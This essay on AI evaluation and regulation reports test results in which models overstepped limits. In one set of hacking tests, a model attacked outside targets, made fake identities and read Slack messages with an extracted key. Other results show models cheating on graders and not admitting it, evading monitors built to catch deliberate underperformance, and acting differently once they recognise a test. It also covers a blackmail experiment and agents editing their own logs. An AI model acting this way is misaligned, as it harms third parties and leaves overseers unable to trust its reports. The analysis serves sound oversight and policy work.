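AISI used its own version of Petri to test GPT-6 Astra before release. It based the scenario on real supply-chain attacks, in which someone plants malicious code in software that other people download. One set of cases came from AISI's own laboratory. In 122 runs of a hacking test with live internet access, AISI found 19 unauthorised actions across 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. OpenAI points out that the agents had been given a list of permitted targets but no rules for using the internet.

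In the simulation, the model faces a difficult hacking exercise, earlier attempts have failed, and internet access seems to have been left on by accident. Other AI models generated the response to every command, so no real systems were at risk. AISI also switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside the exercise in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. Astra created fake identities to deceive software developers and posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews.

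AISI then rewrote the instructions to rule out the internet explicitly. According to OpenAI's system card, Astra still attacked in 2 of 500 samples, down from 60 of 499 (12%) with the original wording. That 12% is well below the 29.2% that AISI published almost four weeks later. The 12% and 29.2% figures may come from different versions of the test or different ways of counting.

The large fall suggests that much of the behaviour depended on an ambiguity. A developer could reasonably conclude that clear instructions are an easy and effective safeguard, though not a complete one, because customers routinely write vague instructions. Astra also often asked for permission before it attacked, which the older models never did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval even when it had noted that a human probably hadn't written the reply, which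 is hard to explain as a misunderstanding.

The comparison with Sol is less clear for two reasons. First, the headline figure counts completed attacks, so a less skilful model might score lower because its attempts failed. Skill cannot fully explain the gap, though, since AISI also found that Astra engaged in unauthorised attack activity of all kinds at a higher rate than Sol. Second, Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, which may have affected its behaviour.

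### What a system card reports

Developers publish most of their dispositional results in system cards. The alignment section of Astra's card contains OpenAI's own tests and some by outsiders, including AISI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception. AISI's later figures belong beside them:

| Test | What counts as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safety monitor has refused a command (OpenAI) | Retrying it or getting round the refusal | 5% | 0% |
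| The model meets an access restriction at work (OpenAI) | Finding another way to do the task | 64% | 19% |
| Hard hacking tasks with bait nearby (OpenAI) | A substantial attack on the bait | 55% | 0% |
| A message board urges the model to misbehave (OpenAI) | Following the instructions | 52% | 0% |
| Research on the welfare of AI models (Apollo Research) | Falsifying data labels | 36% | 0.17% |
| Past tasks by OpenAI's staff (OpenAI) | A flag for serious misconduct | 0.135% | 0.063% |
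| Hacking exercise with internet access (AISI) | Completing an attack on an outside target | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Astra does better than Sol in every row except the last, where it does much worse. In both hacking tests, the model could attack something outside its assignment after failing at a difficult task. Yet a regulator who had seen only the bait test would have ranked the two models in the opposite order from one who had seen only AISI's test. OpenAI acknowledges that its bait test covers only two planted services and provides limited evidence about other tasks. It did not train Astra on that test, although training did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in general.

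The test on past staff tasks uses real work rather than tasks designed as temptations. OpenAI took 54,218 jobs that its employees had given to its coding agent, Codex. It removed the last step of each conversation and had both models redo it, while another model simulated the tools' responses. A monitor graded the results and flagged Astra 34 times for serious misconduct and Sol 73 times. In one case, a user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Astra extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking.

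Simulating ordinary work gives a better idea of how often misconduct would occur in daily use than staging a temptation does, but the accuracy of the estimate depends on how convincing the simulation is. When a judge model had to pick the real transcript from a pair, it chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected for a perfect imitation. The test also replays only the end of each conversation, so it may miss misconduct that develops over a long job.

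Apollo Research's test shows that a prompt can change even a rare behaviour. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, but in none of another 20,000 runs where the prompt explained what harm inaccurate data would cause. Apollo had only three days for all its tests, and it did not regard Astra's low rates as substantial evidence of good alignment, partly because the model often wrote that it was being evaluated.

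Results like these also go out of date quickly. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI has already tested a successor that broke into a simulated company network in all 12 attempts. The successor may not treat instructions as Astra did.

### Reading the model's reasoning

Most current models write out a chain of reasoning before they act, and reading it helps evaluators tell a mistake from a deliberate breach. In a subset of AISI's runs where Astra was especially likely to go out of bounds, it considered the limits of the exercise every time, so it had not simply forgotten them. In SysAdmin, GPT-5 mini wrote that it would read the checks to build something that satisfied them, which shows that its fake program was deliberate.

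A model's failure to mention cheating is only weak evidence that it didn't cheat. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), AISI reports that every model it tested for cheating in hacking exercises tried to cheat. The models often did not mention the cheating in their reasoning, and they did not reliably admit to it when asked. An evaluator who looked for cheating only in the models' reasoning would have missed cases.

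The method may also be becoming less useful. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning was less likely than that of earlier models to contain incriminating information, and that Astra had more control over what it wrote there. Astra can also do more without writing any reasoning, which leaves only its actions to monitor. When evaluators told it to underperform without being noticed, it could evade monitors built to detect deliberate underperformance. In most of these tests, OpenAI told the model to evade detection, so they measure a capability rather than a disposition. But they are a reason to be less confident in transcripts that show no misconduct. OpenAI says that if the trend continues in later models, it would soon be much less confident that its current monitoring can detect many kinds of misconduct.

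Researchers can instead look at the numbers inside the network while it works. A common tool is a probe, a simple statistical program that learns to use these numbers to distinguish, say, honest answers from dishonest ones. Azarm and colleagues compare it to a lie detector. A probe doesn't rely on the model's own account, which is useful when the output is deceptive. Azarm and colleagues describe research by Panfilov and colleagues in which models responded to dangerous requests with convincing but fake instructions. A grader who read only the text might have concluded that the models were willing to help, when they had in fact misled the person who asked.

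A probe is trained on known examples of dishonesty, so it may miss other kinds. OpenAI lists monitoring of a model's internal activity among the alternatives it is still investigating. For now, a regulator could accept probe results as a reason to run more tests, but should be slow to base a penalty on them.

The company with the log-editing agent has better evidence because it has a second record of what the agent did. Suppose the agent wrote in one of the three runs that it would remove the prohibited command "to keep the log clean", and wrote nothing about the log in the other two. All three still count as edits. The remark helps the engineers decide what to try next, perhaps a clearer instruction about what a clean log means. The two runs without a remark are a reason to keep the second record after release.

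## What a test result proves about later behaviour

The company with the log-editing agent knows what happened in its 200 runs. Before release, it needs to know how often the agent will edit its log in deployment, and a regulator would want to know that too.

### Three edits in 200 runs

The agent edited its log in three of the 200 test runs, so the simplest forecast of its later rate is 1.5%. The sample is small, though, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 4.3%. Three edits could plausibly have come from an agent that edits its log once in 300 runs on average, or from one that does so once in 25.

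The test also put the agent in a tempting situation every time, whereas most real sessions contain no such temptation. Suppose customers start a million sessions a day, and 1 in 10,000 involves a situation like the one in the test. The agent would meet 100 such situations a day and, if the test's rate carries over, edit the log in about 1.5 of them. With the confidence interval, the forecast ranges from one edit every three days to about four a day.

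The figure of 1 in 10,000 is a guess that the 200 runs don't test, and evidence from real coding work suggests that such a guess could be far too low. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examines 8,600 coding-agent transcripts, some from a public dataset and some from the researchers' own agents. It reports severe "monitor evasion", in which the agent weakened monitoring or review without the user's permission, in 1.9% of the public sessions. At a million sessions a day, that would be 19,000 cases. Log editing is only one kind of monitor evasion, and these were different agents, so the two forecasts don't contradict each other. But a company that knew only its test result could be wrong about the daily number of incidents by a factor of thousands.

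A clean result also proves less than people often assume. If the agent had made no edits in 300 runs, its true rate could still be close to 1%, because an agent with a 1% rate has a 5% chance of making no edits in 300 runs (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). As a rule of thumb, after *n* clean runs the true rate is probably below 3/*n*. The company would therefore need about 3,000 clean runs to show that its agent meets the draft clause's limit of 1 in 1,000. If one run contained an edit, it would need about 4,700 runs in total.

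### Failed tests and false alarms

A regulator who sees results from many companies has to ask how often a failed test is right. Suppose that 5% of models would falsify records at work. A test catches 80% of those models, but it also fails 10% of the harmless ones, perhaps because the instructions were ambiguous. Among 1,000 models, the results would be:

| | Fail the test | Pass the test | Total |
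|---|---|---|---|
| Would falsify records at work | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Would not | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 models that fail the test, or about 30%, would falsify records. A pass is more reliable, since only 10 of the 865 models that pass (about 1%) would do so. Tools that predict violence in people have the same pattern of errors, for the same reason.

Now suppose that some of the dangerous models behave well because they recognise the test, so that it catches only 30% of them. It fails 15 of the 50 and passes the other 35, and about 4% of the models that pass are dangerous. The regulator would have put the risk at 5% without any test, so a pass lowers his estimate only slightly, even though it looks exactly like the pass in the first example.

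These results depend heavily on the assumption that 5% of models have the disposition, and in practice nobody knows the real share. If half of all models had the disposition, 89% of those that failed the original test would have it, but so would 18% of those that passed. A share of half may be closer to the truth for some behaviours, such as cheating in hacking exercises, which AISI found in every model it tested.

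### What the EU's code means by external validity

A result has external validity to the degree that it holds outside the test. In the EU's code of practice, Samwald and colleagues define an externally valid result as one that can be used as a proxy for the model's behaviour elsewhere. A developer may demonstrate external validity by describing the test environment, explaining how it differs from the real world, and showing that the tests were varied.

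The code separates this from internal validity, which means the result is accurate for the test itself. Larger samples help only with internal validity. If the company ran its agent 20,000 times on the same faulty program, it would know the rate of log edits on that program to within about 0.2 percentage points, but it still wouldn't know what the agent does with a hospital's billing software.

The code's examples of how to demonstrate external validity are easy to meet. A developer can follow them by describing the gap between the test and real work, without measuring it. None of the examples in the definition involves comparing a forecast with what the model did after release.

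### The blackmail experiment

In June 2025 Anthropic published a study of what it called agentic misalignment, in which AI agents act against the organisation they work for. In one scenario, a model played an assistant pursuing a goal for a company. It learned from an email that an employee who might block the goal was having an affair with a colleague, and it sometimes blackmailed the employee.

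In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) doubt that the blackmail experiment reveals much about how models would behave at work. They work at AISI, which also runs tests of this kind. They point out that, by Anthropic's own account, the scenario closed off other ways of meeting the goal and put strong pressure on the model. They argue that the experiment proves a model can produce blackmail, but is little evidence of how often one would do so in a less contrived setting.

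The paper's title refers to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. The psychologist Herb Terrace raised a chimpanzee called Nim and at first believed that Nim was learning to form sentences. He then recorded every session and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right signs. Nim's longest "sentence", of 16 signs, was a repeated demand for an orange.

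Summerfield and colleagues see similar mistakes in research on scheming. They have four complaints, which they say do not apply to every study:

- Researchers rely on anecdotes. In a famous one, GPT-4 hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit by pretending to be blind. People who retell it often leave out that a researcher suggested the site and did the browsing.
- Many studies lack a control condition. One study of cheating at chess counted unexpected moves as possible attempts to confuse the opponent, though a model might simply have played badly.
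- Researchers rarely specify what would count as scheming. If they tell a model to finish a task at all costs and also to shut down, it has to disobey one of the instructions.
- The language is too psychological. An actor may play a gangster convincingly, but nobody concludes that he is dangerous at home.

They suggest a simple control for the shutdown experiments, which is to give a model equally contradictory instructions about something harmless, such as which of two desserts to recommend. If it wavers just as often, the shutdown results probably reflect confusion about instructions rather than a wish to keep running. The company could run a similar test by telling its agent not to edit a file unrelated to monitoring. If the agent also edits that file in about 3 of 200 runs, it is probably careless with instructions in general.

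Summerfield and colleagues anticipate the reply that a single example is enough if the question is whether a disaster could happen. They answer that when a tennis player wrongly calls a serve out, nobody can tell from that one call whether he cheats or made a mistake. Another reply is that the models' written reasoning often shows them planning to deceive. Summerfield and colleagues accept this as suggestive, but doubt that the written reasoning fully reflects what produced the action. They concede more to the objection that models change every few months, so a study with every possible control might arrive too late to be useful.

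The most important reply for a regulator is that scheming could be catastrophic, so even weak evidence of it should count. Summerfield and colleagues object that scientists should not judge the evidence for an outcome differently because the outcome is serious. They are right, but a regulator also has to decide what to do, and the stakes can properly affect that decision. Someone who thinks she smells gas should open a window even though she hasn't proved there is a leak.

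The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 broke into real servers, so the behaviour was no longer confined to fiction. Summerfield and colleagues had complained that nobody knew how common it was, though they never claimed it was impossible. The attack doesn't settle how often agents do such things in ordinary work, because it grew out of extremely hard test tasks.

### Models that recognise a test

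Contrived tests are also easy for models to recognise. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes an early measurement from 2025, in which researchers showed models 1,000 transcripts and asked which came from tests. On a scale where random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect accuracy scores 1, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents. All the models labelled too many transcripts as tests.

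Summerfield and colleagues caution that a model's ability to sort other conversations into tests and real use is different from knowing, during a task, that it is being tested. Researchers now measure the two separately, as Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The table also includes a later OpenAI study of six models, with figures from Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

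| What researchers measured | In tests | In real use |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, shown a finished transcript, classifies it as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.4% |
| GPT-5.2 writes, while working, that someone is testing its alignment | 1.2–26.8% | 0.018% |
| GPT-5.2 reasons, while working, about how others will check or grade it | 62–76% | 0.12% |
| Six models write, while working, that they are in a test | 57.0–83.7% | 4.6–23.5% |

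The second and third rows cover only tests of alignment. A model may also recognise a test without writing that it has, and these counts would miss such cases.

Newer models seem to recognise tests more often. Anthropic examined Claude Mythos 5.2's internal activity during automated audits for signs that it treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. It found strong signs in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports these figures and complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of whether recognising tests made Mythos behave better or worse, or by how much. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-6.2 Astra also reports more signs of evaluation awareness than for GPT-6 Astra, as thezvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Neo Research found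 the ability to recognise tests in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to Constantin (2026) in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*.

### Better or worse behaviour in tests

Some experiments support the usual worry that a model will behave well in a test and badly afterwards. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when peralice added a line stating that the task belonged to a benchmark that "measures agent behaviour". The same line lowered the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

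The effect of telling a model that it may be monitored varies greatly between models. Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* describes an Indian experiment in which ten models, several of them old or small, faced everyday dilemmas and a rule about how to choose. Researchers told each model either that someone might monitor its answers or that nobody would. The difference in rule-following between the two conditions ranged from about 5 to 50 percentage points across the models, averaged over 32 values, such as sympathy, that the rule might ask a model to set aside.

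OpenAI's study *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how well six models respected warnings and restrictions in tests of long agent tasks and at similar moments in real work. All six did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae.

This seems to be because many models misunderstood the purpose of the test. When models correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, they succeeded in 61.3% of attempts. When they guessed instead that it was about resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads, they succeeded in only 22.8%, presumably because they mistook the real warning for an attack and ignored it.

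Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models about the test. Telling a model only that it was in a test did not significantly change its behaviour. Models did much better when told the test's correct purpose and much worse when told a wrong one. This may also explain peralice's result, because Fable learned from the added line both that it was in a benchmark and that the benchmark was about behaviour.

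The true failure rate could be higher or lower than the measured one, depending on what the model thinks the test is about, so a regulator can't correct for evaluation awareness by, say, doubling every failure rate. Evaluators can estimate the effect for a particular test by varying what they tell the model, as Hsu and Arnesen did. They can also compare runs in which the model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't, but this is weaker evidence because the runs may differ in other ways and a model may recognise a test without saying so. Anthropic's 2026 risk report says that the company's models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

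The other remedy is to make tests more realistic, though this has to be repeated for each generation of models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that a setting that looked real to one generation may look artificial to the next.

### Checking forecasts against real use

The best way to find out whether a test predicts behaviour is to record the forecast, release the model and count what happens. Few published studies do this. Hsu and Arnesen compare tests with real use, but they could match the two kinds of situation only approximately. The most thorough attempt is by Williams and colleagues, who also work at OpenAI and studied only its models. Their method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

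1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Count each known kind. Its rate in the sample is the forecast.
5. After release, count again in real conversations by the same method, and compare.

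They applied this to 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT, from writing forbidden sexual content to deceiving users about which tools the model had used. They forecast the rates for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real ones, although they had updated their method after its release, and made retrospective forecasts for two earlier models. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The simulated conversations also looked natural. The rate at which GPT-5.2 showed signs of evaluation awareness in them was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real use, higher or lower depending on the measure.

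Williams and colleagues also checked whether forecasts correctly predicted if a behaviour would become more or less common. When the real rate changed by at least half, simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time. OpenAI's standard tests, which repeat prompts that made earlier models misbehave, were right 54% of the time, barely better than chance. That comparison covers only forbidden content, because the standard tests don't measure the other behaviours.

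For GPT-5.4, simulation did no better on average than assuming that each behaviour's rate would stay the same as in the previous model. It beat that assumption for 11 of the 20 behaviours, and for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed substantially, so it is mostly useful for detecting change. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but there were 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which engineers may be able to fix.

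Testing agents also requires simulating the tools they use, as OpenAI did when it replayed its staff's past tasks with Astra. In an earlier trial on about 120,000 staff coding sessions, Williams and colleagues' simulated transcripts initially passed for real ones 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5% when they gave the simulator a copy of the code, records of past tool responses and permission to read from the network. A perfect imitation would score about 50%. But realistic transcripts do not guarantee accurate forecasts, and their main comparison with real rates used chat, not agents.

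Rare disasters are even harder to catch in testing. If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million has only about a 10% chance of including it. Simulations based on past conversations also miss requests that users will make only after a new model can handle them.

Outsiders can use the method too, though less accurately. Williams and colleagues repeated it with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent private data.

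Companies monitor their products constantly, but *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) argues that most of the data they record measures things other than alignment. Clicks, response times and completed tasks show whether a product is meeting its owner's goals. An agent could falsify a log without changing any of these measures, or could even improve them by hiding its failures.

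### Training to the test

Developers use test results to improve their models, which can make the test unreliable. Suppose the company retrains its agent after the three edits and repeats the 200 runs until a version makes no edits. If the retraining has no effect and every version has a true rate of 1%, each attempt has a 13% chance of a clean result, and the chance of at least one clean result in five attempts is about 51%. A regulator who saw only the clean result would be badly misled, even though every figure in it was accurate.

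Retraining may also teach the agent to leave the log alone only in tasks that resemble the test, so that it still edits the log elsewhere. Partly for this reason, the EU's code lists keeping test data out of training as one way to demonstrate internal validity. Developers can hold back some tasks, or put distinctive strings of text in test files so they can find those files and remove them from training data.

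A model can learn to treat tests differently without seeing the test in question. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 experiment in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst automatically graded tasks they could find. It cheated readily on graded tasks, but on tests that involved no hacking or grading it behaved no worse than the ordinary version, refusing, for instance, to help with a terrorist plot. When the researchers told it that they would grade its work and made the grader visible, they could get it to do things it had otherwise refused to do.

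This model would have passed if the evaluator had hidden the grader and failed if the grader had been in view. Both tests would have measured real behaviour, since the model might encounter automatic grading in deployment, but an average of the two results would not describe its behaviour in either situation.

The most worrying possibility is that a model learns to avoid traps without becoming more honest. On a set of traps that peralice was developing, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, while the next-best model, Opus 5.5, cheated about three times as often. But some of Fable's solutions did not do what Fable claimed, and it also cheated on an ordinary programming task whose automatic grader had a flaw. peralice tentatively concludes that Fable lies and overclaims about as much as Opus does. If so, the large difference between their scores mostly reflects how they respond to recognisable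 traps.

### Changes after release

An update can make a test result out of date. If the company rewrites the log-editing agent's standing instructions, or a customer connects it to a new tool, the 200 runs were done on a different version of the agent from the one now in use.

A model's behaviour can also change even if the model stays the same, because people start using it differently. Williams and colleagues found that the frequency of the typical misbehaviour varied more while one model was in service than between that model and the next. They caution that OpenAI also updated the models' instructions while they were in service, which may explain part of the variation.

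Even the people who run an agent may be unable to explain a change in it. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) tracks the quality of an agent used for interviews. The agent's scores jumped around 1 June, seven weeks after the last recorded update to the live version. Whether the update took time to show its full effect, someone made a change without recording it, or the agent was interviewing different people could not be determined from the records. This was a change in quality, not safety, but an agent's tendency to edit its log could also shift without a clear explanation.

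### Ranking, investigating and certifying

Test results can support some rankings of models. OpenAI reports that models that did better on the warnings test also tended to do better in real use, even though the test made all of them look worse than they were. Very large differences are the most trustworthy. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that the testing company Gray Swan found that GPT-6.2 Astra exploited flaws in graders at a rate of 0.8% across 25 scenarios, compared with 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A difference that large is unlikely to be luck, but Fable's scores are a reason to check that it also holds in situations that models can't recognise as traps.

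Small differences between test results deserve little weight. Suppose the company's agent edits its logs three times in 200 runs and a competitor's agent does so six times. If the two agents were equally likely to edit their logs, chance would split the nine edits at least this unevenly about half the time. A ranking also holds only for the behaviour and conditions tested, as AISI's results for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol illustrate.

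The evidence best supports using a bad result to start an investigation. In the example above, only 30% of the models that failed the test were dangerous, but that is six times the 5% risk before the test. If the same model then fails a second test of equal accuracy, the chance that it is dangerous rises to 77%. This increase depends on the two tests making unrelated mistakes. If both contain the same ambiguous instruction, the second failure adds little evidence.

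Investigators can also use automated auditing to search for failures. OpenAI reports that its auditing agents have found models that used other people's credentials and models that invented replacement records without telling the user. A search like this can prove that a failure is possible, and engineers can then study and repair it. It can't show how often the failure happens in ordinary use, because the auditor chose the conditions that made the model fail.

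No test described here could show that a model is safe in general. A model may pass because it was run too few times, because it recognised the test, or because training removed the behaviour only in the situations evaluators tested. After 3,000 clean runs, the company could honestly claim only that this version of the agent, with these permissions and instructions, probably edits its log in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs of these scenarios. That would still be useful to a customer who uses the agent for similar work.

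## What a duty to test should require, and what should follow from a bad result

A test that cannot certify a model as safe may still be worth requiring if the law attaches consequences that the results can justify. Three bad runs in 200, for example, warrant an investigation into what went wrong, but they are a poor reason to ban an agent permanently. AI companies, researchers and legislators have proposed several versions of a duty to test.

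### The main proposals

In *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), Shevlane and colleagues paired tests of dangerous capabilities with alignment evaluations, their term for tests of dispositions. They suggested treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or that it was misaligned. The developer would then need very strong evidence from alignment evaluations before deploying it. Under this scheme, a developer whose model showed a bad disposition would lack the evidence it needs to deploy, but the disposition would not itself be an offence.

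Several companies have adopted if-then commitments. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and will delay the model if necessary. The same form could work for a disposition. For instance, if an agent falsifies its log in more than 1 run in 1,000, the developer must keep the log where the agent cannot edit it.

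Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) proposes a binding duty for developers to test their models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Developers would also have to publish a summary of the results and hire an independent evaluator. The framework mentions capability evaluations by name, but it covers dispositions mainly through the risk of losing control and a duty to describe how the model behaves.

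In September, OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the part of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks (*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*). Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI concedes that nobody can yet make such an argument as rigorously for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

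The FRONTIER Act would rely on licensed private verifiers. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, supports the bill and traces the idea to a 2023 proposal for "regulatory markets" by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic. In such markets, the government would set the goals, and licensed private regulators would compete to find the best way to meet them.

The latest proposal comes from Anthropic's chief executive, who set out principles for legislation on 30 November (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), government agencies or licensed third parties would run compulsory tests, and the authorities could block a model if its safeguards had not kept up with its capabilities. Congress may soon be more receptive, since Democrats take control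 of both houses in January (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

### Who must test, and when

Anthropic's framework would cover a developer that trains models with more than 10^25 operations and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The top level of the FRONTIER Act requires both high revenue and high spending. Anthropic's "or" is the better choice because, as King points out, the Act would let a company spend well over $10 billion before it earned anything and still escape the strictest duties.

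Thresholds like these suit catastrophic risks, which probably require a very capable model. They suit log editing less well, because a company too small to reach them could still sell its agent to thousands of offices. For such behaviour, a legislature could base the threshold on how much people use the agent instead of what it cost to train.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a sensible sequence of safety reviews that the company adopted after the Hugging Face attack. A model needs one review before it moves from research to internal deployment and another before external deployment. During training, OpenAI relies mostly on sandboxes and monitoring. As the model gets wider access, its alignment matters more, so the evidence about its dispositions should become stronger at each stage. OpenAI's guidelines for safety cases don't yet require this, since they cover only reinforcement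 learning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

Anthropic's framework has gaps here too. It would require a new safety document when a developer releases a model that is materially more capable than its earlier ones or has materially weaker safeguards. An update that made an agent less honest but no more capable would not require one. Developers would report riskier internal models every six months, so staff might use a model for most of that time before it was reported. Amodei's November proposal is stricter. It would require developers to assess the risks of internal training and use as well as release, and to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to improve its successors. Anthropic itself plans to try a 14-day wait.

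Developers change their agents often, so a full test after every change would be impractical. A law could require the full test after retraining and a shorter one after changes to the agent's instructions, tools or permissions.

### What to test, and who does it

The law should set limits only on a few behaviours that testers can count. It can also require an open-ended search for other problems and a report of the findings, without setting limits on them. OpenAI's position is divided. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, asks Congress for "capability-based" regulation, but also wants developers to be required to monitor their models for misaligned behaviour.

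The definition of an incident should include failed attempts, even those a safeguard stopped. Otherwise a company could lock the log and report a perfect score for an agent that had tried to get past the lock in every run. thezvi makes this point about OpenAI's guidelines in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

Developers can run tests most easily, because they have the model and understand it best. But they can also choose easy scenarios, and they miss problems. Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that METR and Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems in October 2026. A reasonable compromise is for the developer to run the tests while an outsider chooses some of the scenarios, keeps them secret until the test and checks the grading.

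The outsider could be a private company or a government agency. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) examines the federal law that OpenAI proposed in June. She notes that there are only about five frontier developers, so a government team might be faster and more independent than a private industry that has yet to be built.

### What to publish, and who has to prove what

Customers need to know how many test runs a developer carried out, how many went wrong, under which conditions and with which version of the agent. They don't need to see every scenario, and publishing them all would help developers train their models to pass the tests.

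Khan reads OpenAI's proposal as letting the developer write its own safety plan, report on it and decide what to leave out as a trade secret. She suggests filing an unredacted copy with a regulator, which could check whether anything important had been left out. Anthropic would have the independent evaluator comment publicly on whether the omissions were justified.

The burden of proof matters most when there is little evidence. Suppose the legal limit is 1 edit in 1,000 runs, and an agent makes none in 200. A regulator could not prove that the agent exceeds the limit, and the developer could not prove that it complies, since that would take about 3,000 runs without an edit. Whichever side has the burden of proof will therefore lose. If the developer has it, the developer has a reason to do the other 2,800 runs, which it can do far more easily than the regulator.

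*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. For the log-editing agent, the explanation might be that customers will always have an accurate log because the agent cannot write to it, a second computer keeps a copy, and staff investigate any mismatch. This explanation doesn't depend on the agent's honesty, which is an advantage when nobody can be sure the agent is honest.

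A safety case can still fail because its author missed a danger, and thezvi worries that OpenAI's guidelines rely too much on listing the risks. The guidelines also leave approval to OpenAI's own research lead, head of safety and chief scientist. An outside reader with no stake in the release would be more likely to notice a danger the author missed.

Deadlines also affect the burden. Khan objects that under OpenAI's proposal the government could test a model but not block it, and that the developer could release it once a deadline had passed, even if the testers hadn't finished. Models would then be released without complete testing whenever an understaffed agency missed the deadline.

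The developer should have to prove that it tested properly, but if the government wants to stop a release, the government should have to justify the order. One of Anthropic's options would limit the agency further, letting it act only on listed failures, such as a missing evaluation or an independent finding of serious risk, and never on its own opinion of the danger.

### From keeping a record to blocking a release

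A legislature can attach six consequences to a bad result. From mildest to most severe, the developer could have to record it, report it, explain it, or repair the model and test it again, and the regulator could restrict or block the model. The milder consequences are much easier to defend when the only evidence is a disposition.

Keeping a record of every test run costs little, and nobody can investigate a failure without one. OpenAI recommends storing agents' transcripts so that nobody can alter them later. But plaintiffs may use the records in court, so a cautious lawyer might advise a company to test less.

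Reports let a regulator notice patterns across companies. Three edited logs at one company may be the result of a faulty test, but if six companies find the same thing, they may all have bought the same flawed training tasks. Officials who receive thousands of reports will read few of them closely, though, and vague definitions make this worse. A numerical limit avoids disputes over what must be reported. Congress passed a law on reporting serious cyberattacks in 2022, and Khan observes that four years later officials had still not settled which incidents count.

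Requiring the company to explain a bad result helps to separate an untidy agent from one that hides its mistakes. The company might choose the most convenient explanation, so the law could require one that yields a testable prediction. For example, if the agent edits its log because it misunderstood an instruction, a clearer instruction should stop the edits.

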